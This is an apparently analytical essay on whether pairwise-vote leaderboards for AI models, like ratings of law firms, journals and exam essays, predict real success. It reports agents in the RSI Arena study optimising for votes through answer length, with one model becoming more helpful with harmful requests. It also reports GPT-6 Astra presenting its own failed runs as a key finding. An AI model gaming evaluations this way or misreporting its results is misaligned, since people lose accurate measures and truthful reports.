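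Suppose someone deciding whether to sue has a ranking that correctly predicts 60% of plaintiff wins and 60% of defendant wins. Plaintiffs actually win 17% of cases, so they would win about 24% of the cases where the ranking predicted a plaintiff win and 12% of the others. The defendant would still be more likely to win in both groups, but the plaintiff's chance would be twice as high in the first group, which could easily change a decision about whether to settle.

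Mojon and colleagues also tested the forecasts without balancing the cases. They sorted the test cases into six bins by the predicted chance of a defendant win. Defendants won significantly less often than the 83% base rate in the bins with low predictions, and significantly more often in the bins with high predictions. The forecasts therefore separated riskier cases from safer ones, which is impossible if you always predict a defendant win. This result is weaker than full calibration, which would require defendants to win 70% of the cases given a 70% chance.

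The first version of the preprint, from August 2024, also reported that outcomes became less predictable as firms met more often. Perhaps firms that know each other well settle cases when both can foresee the result, so only the close ones reach a judge. If so, even ratings based on court results would be less useful for cases between regular opponents.

### Do the ratings measure skill?

A firm's rating can forecast its wins without showing that the firm caused them, because the rating also reflects which cases the firm accepts. For example, two equally skilled plaintiffs' firms might face similar opponents in the same type of case. One accepts only strong claims, which an average firm would win 40% of the time. The other takes claims that an average firm would win 10% of the time. With a long enough record, their scores would be about 1.8 units, or 311 Elo points, apart. If both firms kept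 choosing cases this way, the ratings would forecast their later results well, but a client with a weak claim would gain nothing by moving it to the higher-rated firm.

Mojon and colleagues discuss the opposite possibility, that clients bring their hardest cases to the best firms, which would make those firms look worse than they are. They think this is uncommon because only large companies with their own legal departments would know enough to do it, and such companies usually stay with firms they already use. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about hard cases, but it doesn't address firms that choose easy ones, because a firm knows far more than its clients about which claims are likely to win.

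Other research suggests that this kind of matching matters. According to Bocconi University, Manconi and Neretina studied large corporate lawsuits and found a pattern consistent with star plaintiffs' firms being matched to cases in which a less prestigious firm might have done about as well. Neyland, in *Who Are the Best Law Firms?*, also ranks firms by outcomes, favoring those that advise companies selling shares to the public for the first time and whose clients face fewer lawsuits afterward. Since a firm could improve that record by accepting only low-risk clients, Neyland and two co-authors use a statistical correction for the kinds of clients each firm attracts. The lawsuit study adjusts for five broad types of case but not for the strength of the claim.

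Settlements are the largest gap in the data. Most legal disputes end in a private settlement, and the study includes only disputes that led to a judge's ruling. A firm that gets excellent settlements and goes to court only as a last resort could have a poor rating. Mojon and colleagues argue that people negotiate with the likely court result in mind, so firms that win more in court may also settle on better terms. They have little direct evidence for this because settlement data are scarce. They also suggest treating a settlement as a third result, like a draw in chess, though this wouldn't show which side got the better deal.

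The labels are a smaller concern. They were 91% accurate, but if defendants won 83% of the cases used to check them, a program that marked every case as a defendant win would already be 83% accurate. Random labeling errors can't explain the result, because they would make the ratings look less predictive than they are. Systematic errors could explain it if the labeling model repeatedly mislabeled the kind of ruling that one firm's cases tend to produce. The same mistake would then appear in both the earlier and later cases, making the ratings look more predictive of court results than they are.

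The researchers also count a case with several firms more than once, because they pair every firm on one side with every firm on the other. A lawsuit with three plaintiffs' firms and five defense firms becomes 15 contests. If the plaintiffs lose, each of their firms gets five defeats from a single ruling, whatever its share of the work. The trimmed data used to fit the ratings contain 63,115 pairings, about seven per case. These provide much less independent evidence than 63,115 separate cases would. Keeping only the firms with the most pairings also favors those that appear in lawsuits with many firms. Mojon and colleagues propose that later work rate firms on the same side as a team. They also note that their data do not follow firms through mergers and splits.

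Winning in court is also only part of what clients want, and the study covers only federal civil cases, so state courts may differ.

Mojon and colleagues acknowledge that firms might change their behavior to improve their ratings if the ranking became popular, but they give two reasons why it should be hard to game. The ranking measures winning, which is what clients want, instead of a stand-in such as revenue. And a firm can't reach the top by beating only weak opponents, because a win that the model rated as likely raises the firm's rating only a little.

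A simple calculation supports the second reason. It ignores the defendant's advantage, sets q to 1, and gives two firms 30 wins in 30 cases. With the study's prior, the firm that beat average opponents, with scores of 0, gets a score of about 3.4, while the firm that beat opponents with scores of -2 gets about 1.7. The model can't discount easy cases in the same way, so a firm that won 30 nearly certain cases against average opponents would also get about 3.4. Firms could therefore game the ranking effectively by turning away clients with doubtful cases, which would hurt the people who most need a good lawyer. AI developers have different ways to influence a leaderboard.

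### What corresponds to votes, and what to task success

The court rulings in this study correspond to task success, and the Vault ranking is the closest counterpart to human votes. Vault Law (2026) says its latest list is based on scores from more than 20,000 associates, who rate the prestige of firms other than their own from 1 to 10 (JDJournal, *Vault Reveals the 2025 "Top 100 Most Prestigious U.S. Law Firms"*). Cravath, Swaine & Moore has ranked first for 11 years in a row. The ALM and Embroker lists are not polls of this kind, so the study's only evidence of crowd opinion is the Vault list of 100 firms.

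All of those 100 firms are prestigious. A ranking can fail to sort the members of such a group even if the group is better than everyone else, just as height is a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional basketball team. The near-zero correlation shows that a client shouldn't choose the tenth firm on the list over the fiftieth because of its place. It doesn't show whether firms on the list win more often than firms that aren't. Similarly, a near-zero correlation within the top ten of an arena leaderboard wouldn't show whether those models do better than the ones ranked below them.

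An arena vote also has a better basis than a prestige score. The voter has just read both anonymous answers, while an associate scores a firm's name and may never have seen its work in court. Vault's failure is strong evidence against relying on reputation, but only weak evidence against blind votes. For a closer comparison, which Mojon and colleagues did not run, lawyers could read anonymous briefs from both sides of a case and vote for the better one, and researchers could check the votes against the ruling.

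Mojon and colleagues fitted their ratings to court results and then used them to predict later ones. The AI equivalent would be a leaderboard fitted to completed and failed tasks, rather than to human votes as Arena's is. Mojon and colleagues' success shows that the Bradley-Terry approach can produce useful forecasts from sparse, lopsided data when a win is the outcome people care about. The 2,064 firms averaged only 61 pairings each, counting every pairing once for each side, while models on Arena's text board in November 2026 averaged about 43,000 battles each.

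Arena's data are better than the court data in one respect. Both models in a battle get the same prompt, and neither developer can turn down a difficult question, whereas law firms and clients choose each other. Differences in task difficulty are therefore less likely to distort arena ratings than law firm ratings.

The rulings are also an unusual kind of success because they depend on persuasion. A litigator's job is to convince the judge, so a lawyer who wins a case the client deserved to lose has still done what the client wanted. But an AI model's answer can win a vote without doing the task correctly.

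## Other fields where pairwise ratings were checked against outcomes

Arena ratings, unlike the law firm ratings, come from opinions, so their closest precedents are other ratings built from people's judgements and then checked against something else. Researchers have run such checks on ratings of school essays and city streets. Sports and journal ratings are less similar, but they show what this kind of test can and can't establish.

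### Sport: results tested on later results

In chess or football, an analyst can build ratings from past games and check them against later ones, but some sports ratings aren't meant to forecast results. Hamilton and colleagues mention a "retrodictive" model of rugby union, which rates teams on the games they have already played. This is useful when some teams have had easier opponents than others.

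When ratings are used to forecast games, their accuracy depends heavily on how evenly matched the players are. Even if an analyst knew every player's true strength, the favorite would win only 57% of games between players 50 Elo points apart, and 76% of games between players 200 points apart. Picking 60% of winners could therefore be close to the best possible result in one league and poor in another, so two rating systems can be compared fairly only on the same set of games.

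Counting correct picks also ignores how confident the forecasts were. Suppose favorites win 64% of games, and one system gives every favorite a 64% chance while another gives every favorite 90%. Both pick the same winners, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. The first system scores 0.23 and the second 0.30. Giving each side a 50% chance in every game would score 0.25, so the overconfident system is worse than having no ratings.

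Competitors' strengths also change between games, and Fang and colleagues describe versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow for this. If the ratings forecast later games accurately, strength lasts from one game to the next and the formula describes it reasonably well. But game results can't show that the ratings measure anything except winning games. The Michigan researchers' test on held-out votes is the equivalent for an arena.

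### Statistics journals: citations tested on an expert panel's grades

*Statistical Modelling of Citation Exchange Between Statistics Journals* (Varin, Cattelan and Firth, 2013) rated 47 statistics journals using their citations of each other, then tested the ratings against a different kind of record. It fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which each citation counted as a win for the cited journal over the citing one. The citing papers appeared in 2010 and the cited papers in the decade up to then.

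The researchers tested the journal ratings against the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research of UK university departments. A department's score was the percentage of its work in the top grade plus a third of the percentage in the second grade. Oxford scored 37.0 + 49.5/3 = 53.5. For each of 26 departments, the researchers averaged the ratings of the journals that had published its submitted articles. They then computed the Pearson correlation between these averages and the departments' scores. This correlation ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

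The correlation was 0.81. The Impact Factor, the best-known alternative, reached 0.69 on the same journals. It counts a journal's recent citations per article. Article Influence, which gives more weight to citations from important journals, reached 0.79. With only 26 departments, the 95% interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.62 to 0.91, so the small lead over Article Influence means little.

Limiting the comparison to similar research seemed to matter more than the choice of formula. When the researchers used the Impact Factor to score articles from all 110 journals in the database's statistics and probability category, its correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.47. They note that probability researchers cite differently from statisticians, so even the best work in probability gets a low score. The Bradley-Terry correlation rose to 0.88 among the 13 departments that had published mostly in the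 47 journals.

The ratings covered just under half of the departments' articles. The panel gave its grades before the 2010 citations existed, so this was not a forecast. The panel's list of submitted articles named the journals. If a journal's prestige influenced both the panel and the people choosing what to cite, the grades and citations would agree more than the quality of the research warrants.

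Averaging over a department also hides much of the variation between papers. In the top-rated journal, 36 of the 446 papers drew a quarter of the citations. Varin and colleagues say that using journal rankings to evaluate individual researchers is often, and perhaps always, inappropriate. They also found that many gaps between journals were too small to be reliable. Merging journals with similar scores left ten groups, and the merged scores matched the panel's grades slightly better (0.82).

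### School work: examiners' choices tested on other marks

Exam researchers in England have tested comparative judgement, a method very like an arena. Examiners read two students' scripts with the marks removed and say which is better. A Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a score for each script, and the researchers check these scores against the same students' marks on other papers.

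Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, reanalyzed earlier trials of comparative judgement at Cambridge Assessment, an exam organization. In four of them, each script had been compared enough times to fit a Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how strongly the fitted scores, and then the scripts' ordinary marks, correlated with marks on the rest of the qualification.

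| Exam paper | Scripts | Bradley-Terry scores | Ordinary marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology, paper 1 | 139 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English language, paper 1 (pairs) | 124 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| English language, paper 1 (rankings) | 137 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| English language, paper 2 | 129 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

So examiners' votes predicted other results well, but usually not as well as marking did. Gill also compared the two methods on pairs of scripts, checking how often each favoured the student who did better elsewhere. Marks did so more often in 16 of 20 datasets. Gill suggests that quick overall judgements may be less accurate, or that they may reward different skills. The second possibility points to a weakness in the criterion, since marks on two papers may agree partly because both were marked in the same style.

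In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher (2018) asked where the predictive power of comparative judgement comes from. They used 150 essays by 16-year-olds, and each essay had been in about 13 comparisons with other essays chosen at random. The resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.57 with the students' English coursework and 0.61 with their English literature results. The corresponding correlations for a single examiner's mark were 0.48 and 0.54.

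That result pits 13 judgements against one, so it doesn't show that comparing essays is better than marking them. Seventeen other examiners had marked all the essays, so Benton and Gallacher could turn their marks into artificial votes. For each pair of essays compared in the real exercise, they looked up another examiner's marks for the same two and gave the win to the essay with the higher mark. These votes did about as well as the real ones (0.56 and 0.65), so putting two essays side by side had apparently not improved anyone's judgement. The gain came from collecting more judgements and combining them statistically. Averaging all 17 marks did even better (0.66 and 0.74).

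An arena can average over far more votes than any exam board could collect. But the examiners' errors were mostly of a kind that averaging removes. Benton and Gallacher, for example, found no sign that examiners making comparisons favored long essays any more than the principal examiner did when marking. These examiners were experienced markers of that exam, and Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, conclude from a trial with geography essays that judges need to be teaching at the level they judge.

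### How adaptive pairing makes scores look too reliable

In Whitehouse and Pollitt's trial, 23 judges compared 564 essays. The scores had a reliability of 0.97, meaning that an estimated 97% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the essays rather than luck. The trial was adaptive, with software using earlier verdicts to pair essays that seemed close in quality.

*The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate this reliability figure, which could exceed 0.8 even when the verdicts were random.

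A small tournament shows how luck can build up in this way. Suppose 16 identical essays go through four rounds of coin tosses, and each round pairs essays with the same record so far. One essay must win all four tosses, and its last three opponents will each have been undefeated until they met it. Wins over strong opponents raise a score more in the model, so this lucky essay gets a high score. With random pairing, an essay could also win four tosses, but its opponents would usually have ordinary records. Adaptive pairing therefore spreads the scores further apart, and the reliability formula counts the wider spread as real differences between the essays.

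A separate group of examiners had also judged the 150 English essays, using adaptive pairing. Benton and Gallacher report a reliability of 0.97 for the adaptive scores and 0.72 for the scores from random pairing. Yet the adaptive scores were slightly worse at predicting the students' other results, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.61 for random pairing.

Arena's pairing is also partly adaptive, but its models have each been through far more comparisons than these essays, which had only about 14 each. Lucky streaks should therefore distort Arena's ratings much less.

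### City streets: votes on safety tested on crime

Most arena voters are members of the public, not experts like the examiners. In *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) collected pairwise votes from the public on street photographs. Visitors to a website saw two images and clicked on the place that looked safer, more upper-class or more unique, depending on the question. The study collected 208,738 votes from 7,872 people in 91 countries on 4,136 images of New York, Boston and two Austrian cities. An image's score was its share of wins, adjusted for the strength of the images it was compared with. This calculation is simpler than a Bradley-Terry fit but has the same purpose.

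Salesses and colleagues compared the votes with the number of homicides in each New York zip code from 2003 to 2011. They don't give a simple correlation between looks and homicides. Each zip code's population, area, income and age explained 69.9% of the variation in homicides, and adding the scores for safety and class raised this to 79.4%. The votes therefore contained some information about violence that the population figures lacked. They were no substitute for those figures, since using looks in place of income and age explained only 52.9%.

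The extra information was about broad areas. The researchers split each zip code's safety score into a part shared with nearby zip codes and a part of its own. In the full model, the shared part was clearly related to homicides, and the zip code's own part was not. Voters could tell districts with more homicides from those with fewer, but there was no evidence that they could do the same for neighboring zip codes. Some of the improvement could also be due to chance, because the researchers fitted and tested the model on the same zip codes and the appearance scores added eight terms to it.

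The result may not extend to other crimes. *An interpretable machine learning framework for measuring urban perceptions* found that London areas a computer model predicted people would see as safer had slightly more theft, with a rank correlation of 0.18, probably because thieves go where the tourists and shops are.

### Software interfaces: preference tested on performance

Software designers have long asked whether people prefer the interfaces they perform best with. Their studies rarely calculate ratings, but they directly compare users' preferences with their success, as later experiments with AI assistants do.

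In an early survey of 57 studies, Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy found that users preferred the interface they performed better with in about three-quarters of cases. Sauro gives the correlation as 0.44. But Nielsen and Levy had to rely on published summaries. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, obtained the raw data of 73 studies and found weaker links. Preference correlated at 0.24 with making few errors and 0.31 with speed. People made errors about 13% of the time with the interfaces they preferred and 18% with the others. The preferred interface was usually a little better, but many individuals preferred one they performed worse with.

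Users were also poor judges of their own success. In the six studies that asked people how accurate they had been, the average correlation between their answers and their actual accuracy was 0.22, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The full set of studies may not be typical, because Hornbæk and Law asked for data from 386 studies and could use fewer than a fifth of them.

The timing of a rating may matter too. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, analyzed 90 usability tests, where people try set tasks such as filing an expense report. Users' satisfaction ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with task completion when given right after each task, but 0.24 when users rated the whole product at the end. Part of this gap comes from different ways of averaging. When Sauro and Lewis averaged each user's results across tasks in both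 cases, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.24.

Nearly all of these tests involved a single product. They show that people who finish their tasks are happier than people who don't, which is weaker than showing that people choose the better of two products. Even the immediate ratings came after the user had tried the task, unlike most arena votes.

### What went with better prediction

A correlation is easier to interpret as a chance of choosing correctly. If two measures both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, then the higher-rated of two randomly chosen competitors is also the better one with probability

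1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where arcsin is in radians. The real data don't follow bell curves exactly, so the last column is approximate.

| What was rated | Criterion | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, averaged by department (Varin and colleagues) | Expert panel's grades | 0.81 | 80% |
| Exam scripts (Gill) | Marks on other papers | 0.67 to 0.77 | 73% to 78% |
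| Essays, random pairing (Benton and Gallacher) | Coursework and literature results | 0.57 to 0.61 | 70% to 72% |
| Interfaces (Hornbæk and Law) | Few errors, speed | 0.24 to 0.31 | 58% to 60% |

The ratings predicted outcomes better when judges could see the quality they were judging. An examiner has the whole essay and knows what a good one looks like. Someone looking at a photograph can see broken windows but not the murder rate, and someone using an interface may not notice a mistake. This pattern is only suggestive, because there are few studies and they differ in many ways at once.

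Pairwise ratings also seem to match outcomes better when the outcome is close to what was judged. Skill in one English paper is nearly the same as skill in another, whereas how safe a place looks relates differently to homicide and theft. But a close outcome measure can make ratings look more accurate than they are if it shares their biases, as may have happened with prestige in the journal ratings. For an arena, agreement with a test that has known answers would be more convincing than agreement with another panel of voters.

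Finally, competitors that differ widely are easier to rank. The journals' scores spanned about 608 Elo points, and the street votes worked for whole districts but not for neighboring zip codes. This effect follows from how correlation is calculated. If ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with success across a whole field, and the relationship is equally noisy everywhere, the correlation drops to about 0.55 among competitors whose ratings are half as spread out. With a quarter of the spread, it is about 0.32, and the higher-rated of two competitors is the better one only 60% of the time. The top 15 models on Arena's text board are this kind of narrow group, spanning only 34 points.

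## Do higher-rated models score higher on tests and graded work?

The most direct way to check an arena's ratings is to give the same models tests with known answers. Researchers have done this many times since the start of 2025, and higher-rated models have usually scored higher. The strength of this evidence depends largely on which models the researchers compared and how they marked the answers.

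### Correlations across mixed groups of models

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) compared Arena ratings with test results for 13 models, after condensing many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into eight underlying skills. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with the Arena ratings, but the correlation varied widely across individual tests. HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with the ratings. With 13 models, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about 0.90 to 0.99. This interval is too optimistic because HotpotQA was the best match among many tests, and some of its lead was probably luck. GSM8K, a set of school math problems, also matched the ratings well, but GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, matched them only weakly.

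For the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), people voted on pairs of anonymous answers in Estonian. The models ranged from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest available. The models' scores from these votes had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with their results on exam questions and 0.80 with their results on defining words. One surprise was that voters ranked the mid-sized Gemma 2 27B above GPT-4o.

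Ratings and test scores can also agree closely because both measure the same fault. In *PersistBench* (2026), six people compared answers from eight models that had stored memories about a user. Higher-rated models failed the automated tests less often. The correlation between rating and failure rate was -0.90 for bringing memories into unrelated topics and -0.88 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The ratings came from only 150 judgements, and with eight models the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about -0.5 to -0.98.

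Most of these researchers were asking the opposite question, whether a cheap test can stand in for human judgement. Their purpose doesn't change the correlation, but it affects how they interpret a poor match. *DR-Arena* (2026) describes an automated contest between AI agents that research questions on the web. Its ranking correlated at 0.94 with the votes on Search Arena, while two established research benchmarks correlated negatively with those votes. *DR-Arena* presents the negative correlations as a weakness of the benchmarks, but they could equally mean that voters preferred agents that did worse research. If benchmark designers keep the tests that match votes and drop the rest, the remaining tests can't provide independent evidence that votes are right.

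### Size and time as shared causes

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) collected many human judgements about only four models, which were different sizes of Llama 2 Chat, an open model family that Meta released in 2023. They had 2,104 paid annotators compare these models' answers with GPT-3.5's on 11,291 single questions and 2,081 longer conversations. They averaged the results into 55 scores per model, one for each kind of request, and correlated these with the models' scores on 160 benchmarks.

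Most of the correlations were strongly positive. The main exceptions were safety and prompts designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, where annotators gave lower ratings to models with higher benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break rules against such answers more easily, or that safety benchmarks may be poor.

They also predicted each model's human scores from its benchmark results, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were close, but the researchers warn against reading too much into them. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark unrelated to human judgement would match the human order by chance one time in 24, and about seven out of 160 such benchmarks would match it. The researchers also found three underlying dimensions in their correlations, but data on four models can't produce more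 than three.

A larger problem is that the four models were nearly the same apart from size. A bigger model usually knows more and also writes better, so its test scores and human ratings would rise together even if the annotators never noticed a factual error.

Release date has the same effect on a public leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scores about 156. GPT-6 Astra later reached 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

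Suppose release date has a correlation of 0.95 with ratings and 0.95 with test scores, and nothing else connects the two. Ratings and test scores will then have a correlation of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. To find out what remains after removing the effect of date, a researcher can calculate the partial correlation:

(r - a × b) / √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

Here r is the correlation between ratings and test scores, and a and b are their correlations with release date. If all three are 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.47. A buyer comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 would choose well by following the ratings, but just as well by picking the newer one, so ratings are useful only if they predict better than release date does.

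*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) shows that votes can follow a specific skill, in this case Basque. Models that improved in Basque tended to get worse in other languages. Arena scores from Basque speakers had a rank correlation above 0.80 with average results on Basque benchmarks, and the match was especially close for tests written in Basque instead of translated from English. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation with the votes on average, and some English and Spanish ones had large negative correlations. General progress can't explain that pattern, so the voters were apparently rewarding good Basque answers. The same ratings would have been useless or misleading for choosing a model for Spanish.

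### RSI Arena: ten models with the same starting point

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran an experiment that nearly eliminates the effects of model size and age. In autumn 2026, ten AI models, working as independent agents, each trained a new chat model from the same unfinished NVIDIA model with the same computing budget. They had up to six days, although two joined late. The resulting chat models were therefore the same size and about the same age, and differed because the agents made different choices about data, training and settings.

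Huang and colleagues tested the models on 20 benchmarks. To put different tests on one scale, they measured how far each model had moved from the unfinished model toward NVIDIA Instruct, the chat version that NVIDIA itself had trained:

progress = 100 × (model's score - unfinished model's score) / (NVIDIA Instruct's score - unfinished model's score)

Overall progress, a model's median across 12 benchmarks, ranged from 32% to 76%. The human ratings came from arena-style battles on a public website and at a conference on language models. The researchers discarded votes cast too quickly and, for the main ratings, excluded battles in which the models could search the web, leaving 795 votes.

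Across the ten models, benchmark progress and human rating had a correlation of 0.73, or 0.72 after style control. This is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ and calculated as

ρ = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and n is the number of models. With ten models, chance alone can produce values up to about 0.65, so 0.73 is probably real. Its size is very uncertain, though, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

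In the published results, the style-controlled ratings and benchmark progress put 34 of the 45 pairs of models (76%) in the same order. Much of this agreement depends on one model, trained by GPT-6 Astra, that came first on both measures. Without it, the measures agree on 25 of 36 pairs (69%), and the rank correlation falls to 0.62, which could occur by chance with only nine models.

The correlations varied widely from test to test. This table shows how scores on several tests, and the length of the models' answers, correlated with the ratings before style control.

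| Measure | What it covers | How it is scored | Correlation with human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real users' chat requests | AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chat requests | AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | Running the code | 0.82 |
| Median answer length | Answers in the arena | Counting | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Fixed answers | 0.77 |
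| BBEH | Hard reasoning problems | Fixed answers | 0.75 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition math | Fixed answers | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition math | Fixed answers | -0.30 |

Results on SciCode and GPQA provide some evidence that voters preferred more accurate models. The GPQA correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring program accepted only answers that ended in a set format. Two models, trained by Step 5 Preview and Muse Spark 1.3, broke this rule in most of their answers. They scored 2.3% and 10.3%, and voters ranked them ninth and eighth. Their low scores strengthened the correlation, but were mostly due to missing or unfinished final lines rather than scientific errors.

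The math results could be partly noise, since the two competitions have only 30 and 33 questions. But the long reasoning that helps a model on a test can also hurt it in an arena. The Muse-trained model had the best AIME score, 66.7%, because it had learned to reason at length before answering. In the arena, this reasoning sometimes used up all the space for the answer, and users saw a short or forced reply.

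Answer length predicted the ratings about as well as benchmark progress did. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference was probably reasonable, since the lowest-rated model, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers with a median of only 473 characters, and a fifth of them were under 150. Length still had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings after style control. The correction may have been incomplete, or the models that wrote more may also have given better answers, and we can't tell which from the votes.

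### Why agreement with an AI judge is weaker evidence

WildBench had the highest correlation, 0.95, but SciCode's correlation of 0.82 is better evidence about task success. SciCode's scores come from a program that runs the code and checks the result, while WildBench's come from another AI model that reads the chat answers and rates them. That model's task is much like a voter's, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that both people and AI judges prefer longer answers. WildBench's requests also come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied most of the ready-made questions in the RSI Arena.

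A simple case shows how much a shared bias can matter. Say that voters and an AI judge both respond equally to correctness and polish, and that the two qualities are unrelated across models. The human ratings then have a perfect correlation with the AI judge's scores, but their correlation with correctness is

c / √(c² + p²)

where c and p are how much the models vary in correctness and polish. If they vary equally in both, this correlation is 0.71. If polish varies twice as much, it is 0.45. If all the models are equally correct, the ratings contain no information about correctness, although they still match the AI judge perfectly.

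AI judges don't always agree with voters this closely. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) examined rankings in which an AI judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed model, called the anchor. Across different anchors, these rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the judge's ranking from all possible pairings, but only 0.48 with Arena's human ranking. At 0.48, the judge and the voters ordered 74% of model pairs the same way. That is close to the 76% agreement between benchmark progress and votes in RSI Arena, where the Spearman correlation was 0.72. Kendall and Spearman correlations are on different scales, so studies that use different ones can seem to disagree more than they do.

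### What happened after the agents saw the votes

In RSI Arena's second stage, each agent received the battles its own model had played and spent up to three more days improving the model. New battles then produced 1,096 usable votes. The correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled rating fell from 0.72 to 0.30.

Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA Instruct in the human ratings, but benchmark progress rose by a median of only 2 percentage points. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points and 4 points of benchmark progress, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because it stopped ending its answers in the format the tests required. It also gave much more help with harmful requests, raising its score on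 a test of such help from 2.6 to 24.5.

Not every model needed longer answers to do well in the votes. The Step-trained model gained 98 rating points with answers of about the same length as before, and the Astra-trained model kept its place with much shorter ones. One agent, however, concluded from its battles that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its model to write more.

The fall from 0.72 to 0.30 could be due to chance, because with ten models the interval around 0.30 runs from about -0.4 to 0.8. The correlation between the changes in the two measures, -0.19, is equally uncertain. The agents had extra time and computing as well as the votes, and each ran only once. The individual cases are firmer evidence, and they show that a model can gain many rating points without getting better at the tests.

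### Why close competitors are harder to rank

AI models, like journals and city streets, are harder to rank when they are close together, and the range-restriction formula gives the size of the effect. If r is the correlation across the whole board, and a smaller group has k times the board's spread in ratings, the correlation within the group is

k × r / √(1 - r² + k² × r²)

The formula assumes that test scores scatter around their expected values by the same amount everywhere on the board. In a narrow group, the ratings differ less but the scatter is as large as ever, so more of the difference between any two models comes from scatter. Starting with a correlation of 0.90, the formula gives these results:

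| Spread of ratings in the group | Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated model is better |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the whole board | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| One-fifth | 0.38 | 62% |
| One-tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

The last two rows are closest to the choice most buyers face. In September 2026, the models that Arena listed as the best at their price had ratings from 1,274 to 1,506, a range of 232 points. The top ten on the November text board spanned only 26 points. A buyer could reasonably use the ratings to rule out a model near the bottom of the price list, but a reported correlation of 0.90 is little reason to prefer the first-ranked model to the eighth.

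### Epoch AI's hand-graded work

Epoch AI has tested some of these top models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards they would use for a human employee, broken down into a list of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

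A score of 65% still meant failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An arena voter who saw only a confident summary would have been unlikely to catch the mistake.

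In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. An index can hide such differences because it averages over many skills. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

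Arena's ratings don't show which measure was right about the two newer models. On November 22, 2026, Arena had Fable 5.2 in eighth place with 1,502 points. No OpenAI model was in the top ten, so GPT-6.2 Astra either was rated 1,501 or lower or wasn't on the board yet. Arena's voters may therefore agree with Epoch's graders about which model is better, but there is no rating gap to compare with the 17 points.

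Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 make a better comparison, because both had 1,502 points on the same board. Epoch's graders gave Fable 5.1 a score of 65% in October and Fable 5.2 about 82% in November. If the two rounds used comparable tasks and standards, the ratings did not reflect a large improvement in office work. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, one more than Fable 5.1, but scored lower on Epoch AI's index. Its score was about 156, while Fable 5.1's was 164 or 166, depending on the report.

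The Epoch results come from one organization and few tasks. If the gap between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average lead of 17 points over 11 tasks would have a 95% interval of about 0 to 34. But a real improvement also might not show up in votes. Arena describes its text board as a ranking for "everyday chat", and an older model may already handle most everyday requests well, so voters would be left to choose based on polish.

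## Checking whether the winning answer was correct

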